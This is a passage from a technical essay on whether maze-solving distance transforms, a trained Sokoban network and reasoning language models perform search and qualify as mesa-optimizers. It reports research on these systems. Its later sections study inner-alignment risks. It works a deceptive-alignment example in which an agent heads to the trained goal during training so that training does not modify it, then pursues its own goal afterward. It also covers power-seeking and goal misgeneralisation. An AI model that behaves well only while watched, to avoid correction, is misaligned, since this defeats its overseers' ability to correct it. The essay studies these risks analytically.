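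The forgetful program is a game-tree search with one player, so it performs selection by Demski's standard. The program with storage makes the same comparison at each cell but skips the repeats. This is memoization, which Wentworth mentions as a general-purpose way to make search efficient. It seems wrong to say that skipping repeated work stops a program from selecting. A strict reader could still insist that selection requires complete candidates, and Demski's description allows this reading because it offers a loose cluster of features rather than a formal definition.

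Commenters on Demski's post also ask whether the fast Fourier transform is search, but nobody in the thread settles it. The algorithm splits a signal into frequencies and saves work by reusing partial sums, much as the distance transform reuses partial routes. Reusing work isn't enough to make an algorithm a search, since the Fourier transform does this but, unlike the distance transform, has no better or worse outcomes to choose from.

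### One field, three procedures

The hidden field in CRAM, the maze solver with 29 parameters, is a sharper test because very different procedures produce exactly the same numbers. The first step of the derivation below comes from Hoover and colleagues' paper, but the rest goes beyond what they report.

Hoover and colleagues define the field as the minimum of an energy,

$$E_z(z)=\sum_i\Bigl[\tfrac m2 z_i^2-\tfrac12\sum_{j\in N(i)}z_iz_j\Bigr]-z_G,$$

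where $z_G$ is the value at the goal and $m$ is greater than 4. The energy has a single lowest point. Their update, in which each cell adds up its neighbours' values (plus 1 at the goal) and divides by $m$, is a step of gradient descent on this energy. So CRAM computes the field by a method that Vendrov considers a central example of search.

Once the field stops changing, every cell satisfies $mz_i-\sum_{j\in N(i)}z_j=g_i$, where $g_i$ is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix of the open cells, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 otherwise, and let $e_G$ be the vector with a 1 at the goal and zeros elsewhere. Then all the equations together are

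$$(mI-A)\,z=e_G.$$

This is an ordinary linear system, so Gauss-Jordan elimination can solve it. The ring shows how little this resembles following a route. Take $m=5$, and write $z_d$ for the value at distance $d$ from the goal, since the two arms of the ring mirror each other. The equations for the cells at distances 6 and 5 are

$$5z_6=2z_5,\qquad 5z_5=z_4+z_6.$$

The first equation gives $z_5=2.5\,z_6$, and substituting this into the second gives $z_4=11.5\,z_6$. Because of this ratio, the agent at row 3, column 3 moves right. The calculation took two substitutions, starting from the far side of the ring, and did not spread a wavefront from the goal.

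The same system can also be written as a sum over routes. Because no cell has more than four neighbours and $m>4$, we can expand the inverse matrix as a geometric series:

$$z=(mI-A)^{-1}e_G=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{A^k e_G}{m^{k+1}}.$$

The entry of $A^k e_G$ for cell $i$ is the number of walks with exactly $k$ steps from $i$ to the goal. A walk may revisit cells, and may even cross the goal and come back. So the value at cell $i$ is

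$$z_i=\sum_{w:\,i\to G}m^{-(\text{length}(w)+1)},$$

a sum over every walk $w$ from $i$ to the goal, in which each extra step divides a walk's weight by $m$.

For the cell to the agent's right, the single four-step walk contributes $5^{-5}$, or 320 millionths. Six walks of six steps add 76.8 millionths, and 29 walks of eight steps add 14.8. The total over all walks is about 414.9 millionths, so the shortest walk accounts for 77% of it. The cell on the left has two six-step walks, one in each direction, and its total is 36.1 millionths. On the open ten-by-ten grid, the far corner's value contains 48,620 terms of size $m^{-19}$, one for each shortest route, although each cell's update adds at most four neighbouring values.

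A program could therefore compute this field by gradient descent, by elimination, or by listing walks, scoring each by length and summing the scores until the remainder was negligible. On Vendrov's scale, elimination is not search, gradient descent is a central example of search, and listing walks is the most extreme example. Yet all three programs would return the same field for every maze and goal, up to rounding.

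A formula therefore cannot show whether a program evaluates options. The sum over walks has a term for every option and gives better options higher scores, but it describes only the answer the program computes, so it is equally true of the program that just did elimination. Similarly, a network whose output matches the solution of a linear system may still contain search.

A definition based on procedure can still separate the programs, but only by their intermediate states. When gradient descent starts from zero, the field after $n$ updates is exactly the sum over walks of fewer than $n$ steps, and more distant cells are still at 0. Elimination produces modified equations, in an order that need not follow distance from the goal. A program that lists walks would hold individual walks in memory. Researchers could look for these differences inside a trained network.

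The procedure probably doesn't matter to someone who only wants to give the system a new goal. In all three programs, we change the goal by moving the 1 in $e_G$ to another cell, and all three then send the agent along the same new route. The procedure matters more when we want to know how long the computation takes or what happens if it stops early.

The underlying mathematics was used earlier in control theory. *Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (Todorov, 2006) studies agents that can change the odds of their next steps but are penalised for departing from a default behaviour. Bellman's equation normally contains a minimum, but for these problems an exponential transformation of the value function makes it linear. The method can approximate shortest paths to any precision. In lecture slides, Todorov (2014) used a random walk on a graph as the default and a constant penalty $\rho$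 per step. If $z$ is the transformed value, $-\log z/\rho$ approaches the distance as $\rho$ grows. Similarly, for CRAM's field, $-\log z_i/\log m$ approaches the distance plus 1 as $m$ grows. The distance transform is thus the limiting case in which the shortest walks outweigh all the others.

In *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) say that such problems have a path-integral interpretation, as a weighted sum over possible trajectories. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* applies the linear form to the brain and notes that a single layer of a simple linear network could compute the values from a matrix of closeness between states. This matrix stays the same when the goals change. For CRAM's field on the ring, the corresponding matrix is the inverse of $mI-A$, with 144 entries. A network that stored it could compute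 the field for any goal in one multiplication, without sweeps or comparisons, but new walls would require a new matrix.

### Language models that write out their routes

Some language models solve mazes by a procedure that is much easier to recognize as option evaluation. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models from four companies pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest path as a list of moves. The benchmark has a core set of 100 generated mazes and ten harder ones of 20 by 20 cells. Without using tools or running code, a model had to state correctly whether a path existed, give the right length, and return a path that matched one in the answer key.

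The amount of text that a model could write before answering made an enormous difference. These are the numbers of core mazes solved at three settings for reasoning effort:

| Model | None | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved all eight mazes that had few or no walls, but only two of the 15 in which a quarter of the cells were walls. Evidently, it could read the pictures but needed written reasoning steps to find a way around obstacles. GPT-5.4 without reasoning claimed to find a path in 25 of the 28 core mazes that had no path, and with medium reasoning effort it made this mistake in six. A distance transform automatically detects when a maze has no path.

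When the reasoning is visible, the model first transcribes the picture into rows of walls and open cells. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 then tries a path, runs into a wall, tries another, counts its moves, and compares its length with those of other paths before choosing one of 11 moves. These are whole plans, each with a score, so the example meets even a strict version of Vendrov's criterion. The answer was still wrong because the model had transcribed an 8-by-8 maze as 10 by 10.

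Rodríguez Salgado also gave the models the correct grid as text, to separate reading the picture from finding the path. With the text grid, at low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90 mazes instead of 31, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 instead of 2. This is strong evidence that these models failed mostly because they misread the pictures. Models told not to write out a grid or search step by step didn't switch to another method. Sonnet 4.6 wrote out the rows anyway, and GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes instead of 19, a difference too small to mean much.

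The paper concludes that all the models use brute-force search, but for the best ones the evidence is indirect. It consists of scores that rise with the reasoning budget, large differences in token use, and failures on long paths. Total tokens (word fragments) used, divided by the number of mazes solved, ranged from 1,096 for GPT-5.5 at low effort to 15,171 for Gemini 3 Flash. On the 20-by-20 mazes, GPT-5.5 at medium effort solved four of ten, three of which had no path. It ran out of tokens on two others. On three more it gave the right length but a path that didn't match the key. Some of those paths may have been correct, because the key stores at most 50 shortest paths per maze, and even a ten-by-ten room can have 48,620.

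A model that wrote out a distance field would show much the same pattern. It would need room for up to 400 labels on a 20-by-20 maze, improve with a larger token budget, and fail when the budget ran out. The paper calls the models' method "effectively BFS in prose", but Opus 4.6 tried one complete path after another, which breadth-first search doesn't do. We can't determine which of these algorithms a model used from token totals alone.

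Mazes of the same size with different numbers of loops could help show whether a model lists routes or labels cells. Each independent loop can double the number of routes while adding hardly any open cells, so a model that lists routes should need far more text as loops are added, while one that labels cells should need about the same amount. An empty room would be a poor test because any direct route is a shortest one, so the model doesn't need to compare several.

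## A trained Sokoban network described as a mesa-optimizer

In Sokoban, an agent has to push every box in a walled grid onto a target square. It can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner is stuck. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues partly reverse-engineered a neural network that learned to play the game from reward in *Interpreting learned search* (2025). They present the network as a mesa-optimizer and say that their work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative". They use "agentic" to distinguish it from transformers that fit a regression to the examples in their input, which they consider hardly agentic. A revised version of the paper appeared at a 2026 conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

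The network has about 1.29 million parameters and receives a picture with one pixel per square. Its core is a stack of three recurrent convolutional layers, which it runs three times before each move, so it applies nine layers in sequence. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, making 96 in total, and each channel has one number for every square of the grid. The network carries these numbers over from one move to the next.

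Researchers at FAR.AI in Berkeley trained the network on 900,000 levels, each a 10-by-10 grid with four boxes. The reward was +10 for solving a level, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and −0.1 for every step. The training was model-free, meaning the researchers gave the network neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure. Unlike a value iteration network, it has no built-in map of values or maximum over actions. It does apply the same weights at every square, and most information passes between nearby squares, as in a distance transform.

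A distance transform could solve Sokoban exactly by labelling every arrangement of agent and boxes. With four identical boxes and no inner walls, the 8-by-8 area inside the outer walls has about 38 million arrangements. The network carries fewer than 20,000 numbers from move to move, so it can't be storing a label for each arrangement. It plans a path for each box separately on the grid itself.

### Evidence of planning before the mechanism was known

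Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the architecture in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They argued that a planning system should cope easily with new situations, because a simple learned function will struggle to cover every possible layout. They also showed that the network solves more levels if it receives the first image several times before moving. In FAR.AI's version, six of these "thinking steps" raised the solve rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium-difficulty levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. More than 16 steps made the results slightly worse, whereas extra sweeps leave a finished distance field unchanged.

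Extra time might improve the network's results by letting it plan, or only by letting it compute more complicated features of the current position. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore used probes to look for plans in the network's activations, then intervened on the activations to confirm that the plans they found affected the agent's behaviour. During training, the plans emerged at the same time as the ability to benefit from extra computation. The network's algorithm strongly resembled a parallel bidirectional search, which grows paths from the start and the goal at once.

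In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) measured how far ahead the network plans. Their probe for the direction in which a box will leave a square predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to change the probe's prediction, the agent's action changed to match 49.3% of the time. Some of these edits would have required a push that obviously gets a box stuck, and the agent tended not to make it. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate was 82.5%.

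The agent often walks in circles before it starts pushing boxes. Its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, which suggests that it has learned to give itself more time to plan.

Even so, they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They defined search as producing rival plans, whole or partial, predicting how each would turn out and picking the best. They had found plans but no representation of a plan's value, and the effect of thinking time didn't correlate with the number of nodes that A\* expands on a level. In the 2025 paper, the team argues that the value representation they had not found is in the same activations as the plan.

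### How the network grows a path

Suppose a box in the top left corner of a 3-by-3 area has to reach a target in the bottom right corner, with no walls in the way. A distance transform that counts pushes and ignores the agent's position gives the labels on the left. The network might store the path on the right:

```
distance field     stored path
4 3 2              ↓ · ·
3 2 1              ↓ · ·
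2 1 0              → → T
```

The path channels hold these arrows. A strong activation in a "down" channel at some square means the plan is to push a box down from there. Other path channels hold the agent's own movements or combine several directions.

Like the version of the distance transform that stores an arrow in each cell, the network can read off the next move without comparing labels. But the distance transform covers the whole area, so a box on any of the nine squares has a route to the target, while the network has arrows only along the paths it has grown so far.

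Some path channels represent moves in the next ten or so steps, and others represent later moves. If two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions, a short-term channel holds the first move and a long-term channel holds the second. After the first box has passed, the second move transfers to a short-term channel. A distance field with one label per cell can't represent both moves, so it would need extra copies of the map, as it did for the goal of visiting two cells.

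The network builds paths from both ends, whereas a distance transform spreads only from the goal. The network's first filters detect boxes and targets a few squares away, then activate arrows leading away from each box and arrows leading into each target. Weights that the researchers call plan extension kernels lengthen these path fragments by one square per convolution. Some kernels extend a path forward from a box, and others extend it backward from a target, until the two fragments meet.

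The two methods also spread differently. A distance transform's wavefront advances equally through every open neighbour. The network's kernels for continuing straight are stronger than its kernels for turning, so a path usually continues straight until it can go no further, then turns. Paths also tend to extend towards boxes and targets when these are within 10 to 15 squares of each other, and Taufeeque and colleagues have not explained how.

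A more important difference is that the strength of an arrow doesn't measure the length of the path. A distance transform adds 1 with each step away from the goal, so each label records a path length, but the extension kernels pass on activation without adding a fixed amount for each square.

Extension has to stop at walls, at targets and next to boxes. The kernels alone would spread activation into these squares, so the network cancels it with negative contributions. A distance transform needs no such cancellation at walls because it never labels them.

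Negative activation also lets the network abandon a bad path. When a path runs into a wall, the activation there becomes negative, and the extension kernels carry the negative value back along the path, weakening its arrows one after another. An alternative that was too weak before can then take over. The network has to erase failed paths because its arrows contain no distances. A distance transform can leave its labels in a dead end, since an agent following lower labels never enters the dead end on its way to the goal. Dead-end filling also erases, but it removes dead ends everywhere in the maze, while the network erases only the paths it has tried.

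Finally, where two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one stays active. The researchers tested this in a level like the example above, in which going down first and going right first are equally good. Both paths were active at the start, and within two moves the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers set the weights connecting the two directions to zero, both paths stayed active. This competition corresponds roughly to taking the minimum in a distance transform, except that it compares activation strengths instead of path lengths.

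### Tests of the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested which channels carry the plan from move to move by erasing the memory of one group of channels at a time. They replaced the group's activations with those the network computes from a blank state when given only the previous picture. This keeps the group's immediate calculations but removes anything it built up over earlier moves.

Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the path group is larger, the researchers also erased the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. This is good evidence that the path channels hold most of the plan. The other channels matter somewhat, and the researchers could not say what 21 of them do.

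The box-movement channels also track upcoming moves much better than the current positions of objects. A linear formula that included upcoming moves predicted the channels' activations with an average correlation of 66.4%, compared with 20.8% for a formula that used only current positions.

In another test, the researchers edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. They collected 10,000 moves for this test:

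| Channels edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the grid | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |

The first two rows are little evidence about planning, because their channels extract the next move from the finished plan and pass it to the output. The 86.3% for box movement is more informative. The score for agent movement is low partly because the agent-movement channels only matter when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was pushing one.

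In one 20-by-20 level, the network pruned a path that had reached a dead end. The path grew backward from the target, passed a junction, hit a wall, turned and hit another wall. Negative activation then travelled back along it, and the network tried the other branch at the junction, which led to the box. When the researchers forced the activation near the second wall to be positive, the network didn't backtrack, and its plan went straight through the wall.

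They then searched 512 levels for cases where an arrow lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to negative activation having other functions in the short-term channels, such as suppressing rival directions and avoiding pushes that would get a box stuck. This is plausible, but it means the test clearly supports the pruning account only for the long-term channels.

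The 2025 version of the paper describes a single trained network. It reports fair confidence, but no proof, that other networks with the same architecture would learn the same algorithm. The revised version adds networks from four more random seeds, which can show whether the algorithm was an accident of one training run, but not whether a different architecture or game would lead to it.

### A path of 13 squares instead of 7

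The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so an agent that had adopted this objective exactly would value short paths. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network does. They built a level with two paths from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They then wrote both paths into the network's starting state, leaving two squares of each for the network to fill in.

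The network completed both paths and selected the longer one, which had 13 squares. Straight-line extension had given the longer path a higher activation by the time that path reached the target, and the longer path suppressed the shorter one. When the researchers left three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, the network selected the short one.

They conclude that the values in the path channels "do not capture plan length at all". The network normally finds short paths because each path grows from scratch by one square per convolution, so a shorter one usually connects first. The extension kernels encode the preference for short paths, so the network does not need to compare lengths.

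A distance transform would not make this mistake. Suppose a programmer writes correct labels along most of both paths, starting at the target and stopping two squares before the box. The box's square would get a 13 from one side and a 7 from the other, and the rule would keep the 7 even if the 13 arrived first. Because He and Wu's wave keeps no count, it could fail as the network did. If one front started two steps from the box on the long path and another started three steps away on the short path, the first would arrive sooner and the agent would take the long path.

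A preference for short routes can therefore be a stored quantity or a side effect of how fast activity spreads. Researchers can distinguish the two only by interfering with the timing of that spread.

The experiment used one level and artificial starting states, which the network may never produce by itself. It shows that the network can choose a longer path over a shorter one, but a single level is weak evidence that the activations *never* reflect length. The network also has a second output, which estimates future reward and is used only in training. The researchers think this output probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network does compute something close to path length, but doesn't use it to choose the path.

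### Larger levels

The network's output layer only fits 10-by-10 grids. To test larger ones, the researchers replaced it with a 135-parameter probe that reads the next move from the last recurrent layer, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The modified network could solve levels with two to three times the area of the training levels.

The network failed on some simple levels that were larger still. It solved a zig-zag of parallel alleys up to 15 by 15 squares but no larger. It solved the level from the pruning example at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. Activation faded as a path grew, and on the largest version the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

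Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and the other level up to 40 by 40. The revised version's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but this looks like a mistake, because the appendix and its figures give 1.2 for the successful runs. At 1.4, the plan in the 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop and the activations elsewhere became chaotic.

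A toy calculation illustrates why such a small change may matter. If each extension kept 80% of the activation, a path would have 3.5% of its original activation after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the activation grows with every square and a weak negative signal can no longer cancel it. The real network limits how large its activations can get, so these numbers are only illustrative.

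On a larger map, the Sokoban network needs different weights as well as more time, whereas a distance transform needs only more sweeps because its labels don't fade.

### Does it meet the 2019 conditions?

The network fits Taufeeque and colleagues' loose description of a mesa-optimizer, but Hubinger and colleagues use a stricter one with four conditions: internal search, candidates, scores and an explicit objective.

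The best-supported requirement is that the system does the searching. Paths form, fail and are replaced by others while the network is running, and the pruning example shows that preventing a path from failing changes the plan.

The network also has candidates, if partial paths count. Two paths for the same box can be active together before one suppresses the other, which is closer to option evaluation than a distance transform's synchronous sweeps are. In their conference slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues define search or optimization as an algorithm that "considers many plans & picks the best one" by some criterion. In the experiments, however, each box has only a few rival paths, and the winner is usually the first to connect.

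The activations act as scores, since the stronger path survives, but it is less clear what they measure. They fall when a path hits a wall, which is useful information about the plan, but they also depend on how straight the path is. The researchers report that moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan wins in a way that doesn't match which plan is best. The scores seem much better at separating paths that work from paths that don't than at ranking the ones that work.

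The weakest part of the case for calling the network a mesa-optimizer is the requirement that it have an explicit objective. Eight channels mainly mark the positions of targets, and paths grow from those positions, so the network does represent where boxes should go. However, the researchers have not found a quantity that the network uses to compare plans, such as "boxes on targets, minus a penalty for each step". The slides describe only "sort of a value function". A defender could argue that the target marks and the strength of a connected path together are the objective, just as the marked cell and the labels are in a distance transform. That argument accounts for the destination but not for the step penalty, which a distance transform stores in its labels and this network apparently doesn't use.

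There is good evidence that the Sokoban network searches, but it represents only part of an objective, which makes it nearly the opposite of Demski's guided missile, which represents its objective but does not search. The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer is therefore plausible but not established under the 2019 definition. The team also found in 2024 that the network probably does not search, which is another reason for caution, although the later evidence of pruning and competition addresses much of this concern.

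### Does it meet Wentworth's?

Wentworth asks only whether a process takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well. The Sokoban network takes its goal from the picture, and four targets can be placed in an open 8-by-8 area in 635,376 ways. Without any thinking steps, the network solved 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels, which were not in its training data. It is therefore retargetable in the same sense as a distance transform.

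It is also limited in the same way, because the picture can show where the targets are but can't specify that the plan should keep the boxes out of one row or put a particular box on a particular target. The problems cover many levels but only one game. They are more varied than those a distance transform handles on a plain grid in that they include boxes that move, but they cover a narrower range of map sizes.

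FAR.AI's research on Sokoban grew out of a small project on a maze-solving network. The project's write-up, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, calls that network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too limited to teach us much about more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban network has a harder task, but it too accepts only one kind of goal.

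Taufeeque and colleagues report no test with another kind of goal. Their interventions change the network's next move or a box's path, but the goal is still to put boxes on targets. In the 2024 study, when the researchers forced a worse plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. This is evidence that the network returns to its goal after a disturbance, but it doesn't show that the network can be given a new goal. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), FAR.AI's announcement of that study, described the work as a first step towards detecting mesa-optimizers automatically, understanding their goals and modifying them.

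Researchers could use this mechanism to try a different goal without retraining the network. Adding or subtracting activation in the path channels strengthens or weakens a path, so they could subtract a fixed amount along one row and check whether the network plans around it. They could then vary the amount subtracted and the length of the detour. A system that weighs the penalty against the length of the detour should accept a longer detour when the penalty is larger. If the network avoids the row only when the subtraction is large enough to act like a wall, then it can take a new obstacle as input but not a new measure of a good plan.

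## What the worry about inner optimizers requires

The definition of "optimizer" determines whether a distance transform counts as one, but doesn't affect whether it is dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues write that they are ultimately worried about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

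The risk arguments rely on the model having four properties: an objective of its own that can differ from the training objective, competence in unfamiliar situations, the ability to set and solve subgoals, and a world model that includes training or oversight.

### An objective of its own

A mesa-objective comes from training, not from a programmer. A hand-written distance transform has none, because whoever runs it marks the goal. In a trained network, some other part of the network has to mark it. Suppose the agent that learned among red doors navigates by a distance transform. If that other part marks red things instead of doors, the agent goes to the red furniture. The labels spread by the same rule either way, so studying that rule would not reveal the error.

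Training may not reveal a model's objective. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and the lamp comes on ten seconds later. A model whose objective is to press the button behaves identically to one whose objective is to have the lamp on. A distance transform cannot represent this difference, because the goal mark goes on the button's cell in both cases.

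A wrong objective can also stay hidden because the optimization is weak, which the paper calls suboptimality alignment. The earlier ring provides an example. It has two absorbing cells in row 1, worth 10 at column 2 and 7 at column 4, and each step subtracts 1. Suppose a network has learned these values, but its designers want the agent to go to column 4. All other values start at minus infinity, and the agent is at row 3, column 4.

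After three or four sweeps, only the cell on the agent's right has a finite value, $7-3=4$, so the agent goes right, as intended. On the fifth sweep, the cell on its left gets $10-5=5$, so the agent goes left. An engineer who added sweeps so that the network could handle larger maps would therefore also change where the agent goes on this one.

### Competence in unfamiliar situations

A mesa-optimizer can adapt its actions to a new situation immediately, while training can only correct it afterwards. A distance transform can do this on maps, since it finds a shortest route around walls it has never encountered. This makes a misplaced goal mark more serious. A network that gets lost in mazes with loops might never reach the red furniture, but an agent with a distance transform will take a shortest route there.

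However, this competence is limited to the graph the distance transform receives. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about objectives and procedures that generalize to the real world. If the graph contains only floor and walls, the agent cannot plan to pick a lock or disable an off switch.

The goal also limits how far the optimization can go. One of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot that learned to maximize the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. When it can, it scatters the dust again so that it can sweep more. But an agent on a marked cell has reached 0, the lowest label, and has no reason to do anything else.

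### Subgoals, and why training might favour search

John Wentworth argues that training favours retargetable search, starting from compactness. If a method uses only a few of a network's parameters, the others can take many values without breaking it, so training is more likely to find a setting that works. In a toy network with ten on-off parameters, a method that fixes three of them works in $2^7=128$ settings, while one that fixes eight works in only four.

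The next step is that varied training problems require a general method. A few general pieces take fewer parameters than many specialised ones, so a preference for compact models favours general pieces.

Finally, search benefits from calling itself on subproblems, such as reaching Sacramento on the way to Seattle. It can use the same code for both only if it takes its destination as an input instead of having Seattle built in. Wentworth concludes that training should favour the retargetable version.

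Hubinger and colleagues agree that pressure for short programs favours mesa-optimizers, but they expect pressure for fast programs to disfavour them. They conjecture that the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.

One commenter raised a related objection, using the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Its search could take a new goal, such as having as many pawns as possible, but its shortcuts for judging positions only work for winning. The commenter expected such specialized shortcuts to make a system so much faster that general shortcuts could not compete. Wentworth thinks good shortcuts mostly depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which can guide a search between any two points.

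The distance transform uses no shortcuts, so it has none that could stop working when its goal changes. It is also very compact, and even a trained relative, the CRAM solver, needs only 29 parameters. The distance transform therefore supports the part of Wentworth's argument about compactness.

The distance transform does not support the part of the worry that concerns recursion, because its subproblems all share the original goal. It is retargetable without ever calling itself on a new goal, so finding a retargetable search in a network wouldn't show that the network sets subgoals.

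A larger planner could set them. Suppose that the cell at row 1, column 4 is behind a locked door, and that there are keys at row 3, column 1 and row 3, column 5. The agent is at row 3, column 3. The planner runs the distance transform once from the agent's cell and once from the door:

```
from the agent     from the door
4 5 6 5 4          3 2 1 0 1
3 # # # 3          4 # # # 2
2 1 0 1 2          5 6 5 4 3
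```

Adding the two labels at each key gives a total trip of $2+5=7$ steps with the left-hand key and $2+3=5$ with the right-hand one, so the planner sends the agent to the right-hand key. The planner contains the rule that doors need keys, generates two complete plans and compares their scores, using numbers supplied by the distance transform.

### Does a search routine have an objective?

Before he defined general-purpose search, Wentworth proposed an alignment strategy called "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that training produces a system with a retargetable internal search and an internal concept of what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions. Researchers with good enough tools for reading networks would find both and make the concept the target of the search. Wentworth argued that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because people would set the internal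 objective directly. They would still have to choose the right objective.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the systems that matter would contain such a search. In the comments, he described two kinds of system Wentworth might have in mind. The first generates useful subgoals, turns them into problems for an A\* subroutine, and acts on the results. The second is itself an A\* search, with a model of the world and a single fixed goal in its weights.

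Shah expected retargeting to be difficult whether a system calls A\* or is A\*. If it calls A\*, most of the alignment work would be in the part that chooses the subgoals. If it is A\*, the search only ever serves one goal, so training would likely fill it with shortcuts that are useless for any other goal.

Wentworth replied that he was imagining roughly the system that calls A\*, although much of the subgoal selection would happen inside the search. Shah then objected that such a system is not a mesa-optimizer as he understood the term, and asked, "what would its mesa objective be?" He also wondered why, if the plan was to replace the part that chooses goals with a fixed goal, training had not already done the same with reward.

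Wentworth answered that researchers should retarget only the "outermost call" and leave the search able to call itself on subproblems, which is part of what makes it useful. In the locked door example, the outermost call is to reach row 1, column 4, and going to the key is a subproblem. To send the agent somewhere else, researchers should change the outermost goal and let the planner determine whether the agent still needs a key. If they instead fixed the goal input of every run at the door, the agent would arrive without a key.

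Shah accepted that a trained system could have this structure and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail. He still expected real systems to be tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a smaller role. Wentworth argued that people must have a retargetable search, even if they mostly act from habit, because they can take on almost any job, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with the ability to read and edit the brain.

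A commenter later suggested that OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before answering, had undermined Shah's position. Shah stood by it. He agreed that anyone can retarget a chatbot by changing the prompt and that thinking for longer improves results, but he seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform the world would contain an explicit goal that researchers could replace.

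Shah's objection applies to the distance transform in the planner with the keys. The transform works towards a key in one run and a door in the next, so it has no lasting objective. But the same routine could be part of a system with a fixed objective, such as a network whose weights always mark red things. To find the mesa-objective, researchers would have to examine the part that places the mark. Moving the mark once, as in the edits to the maze-solving network, doesn't change what the network will mark next time. If the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer, it is also closer to a system with a fixed objective, since its weights always direct it to push boxes onto targets.

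### A model of the world that includes training

A misaligned model might behave well during training to prevent training from changing its objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and they give three conditions for it:

- The model's objective extends beyond the next update to its parameters.
- The model knows that training is selecting it for some objective, and has an idea of what that objective is.
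- The model expects the threat of modification to end.

They illustrate this with a 3-by-3 grid. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and makes five runs. Training rewards it for reaching corner A at the top left, but its own objective is to reach corner B at the top right in as many runs as possible. The first two runs are training. If the agent heads for B in either of them, training changes its objective, and it goes to A from then on. The agent knows all this. It can reach B three times by going to A during training and to B afterward, but only once if it goes to B immediately.

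With B marked, a distance transform on this grid sends the agent straight to B in the first run. The map contains no information about training, so the plan can't take training into account.

The same update rule produces the deceptive plan if someone supplies a different graph. The nodes now record which run comes next and whether training has modified the agent. Each run costs 1 if it ends at A and 0 if it ends at B. With these costs in place of the usual 1 per step, the labels spread back from the end of the last run:

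| Next run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not modified | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modified | – | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the first run, going to A adds 1 and leads to a node labelled 1, for a total of 2. Going to B adds 0 and leads to a node labelled 4, for a total of 4. The agent therefore goes to A. It goes to A again in the second run and to B in the last three.

The graph and its costs encode all three conditions. The agent goes to B immediately if the costs cover only the current run or if the graph leaves out the modified nodes. If training never ends, going to B at any point gives exactly one visit, so waiting gains nothing.

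Judging a planner by its update rule is risky, because the same rule that finds a way around a wall can also find a way around training. But someone, or some other part of the system, has to supply the facts about training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an advanced model could infer them from its inputs. For example, a model that forecasts technology stocks might read about current AI systems and work out its own situation. A distance transform that receives only walls and a mark cannot do this.

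### Retargetability and keeping options open

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a result that seems to make retargetability itself a risk. They consider a decision rule whose choice depends on a parameter $\theta$, such as a goal or a list of utilities, and compare a smaller set of outcomes $A$ with a larger set $B$.

In their Pac-Man example, $A$ is being killed by a ghost, and $B$ contains two fruits that Pac-Man can reach by staying alive. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A fruit has the highest utility in four of them, so most assignments favour staying alive.

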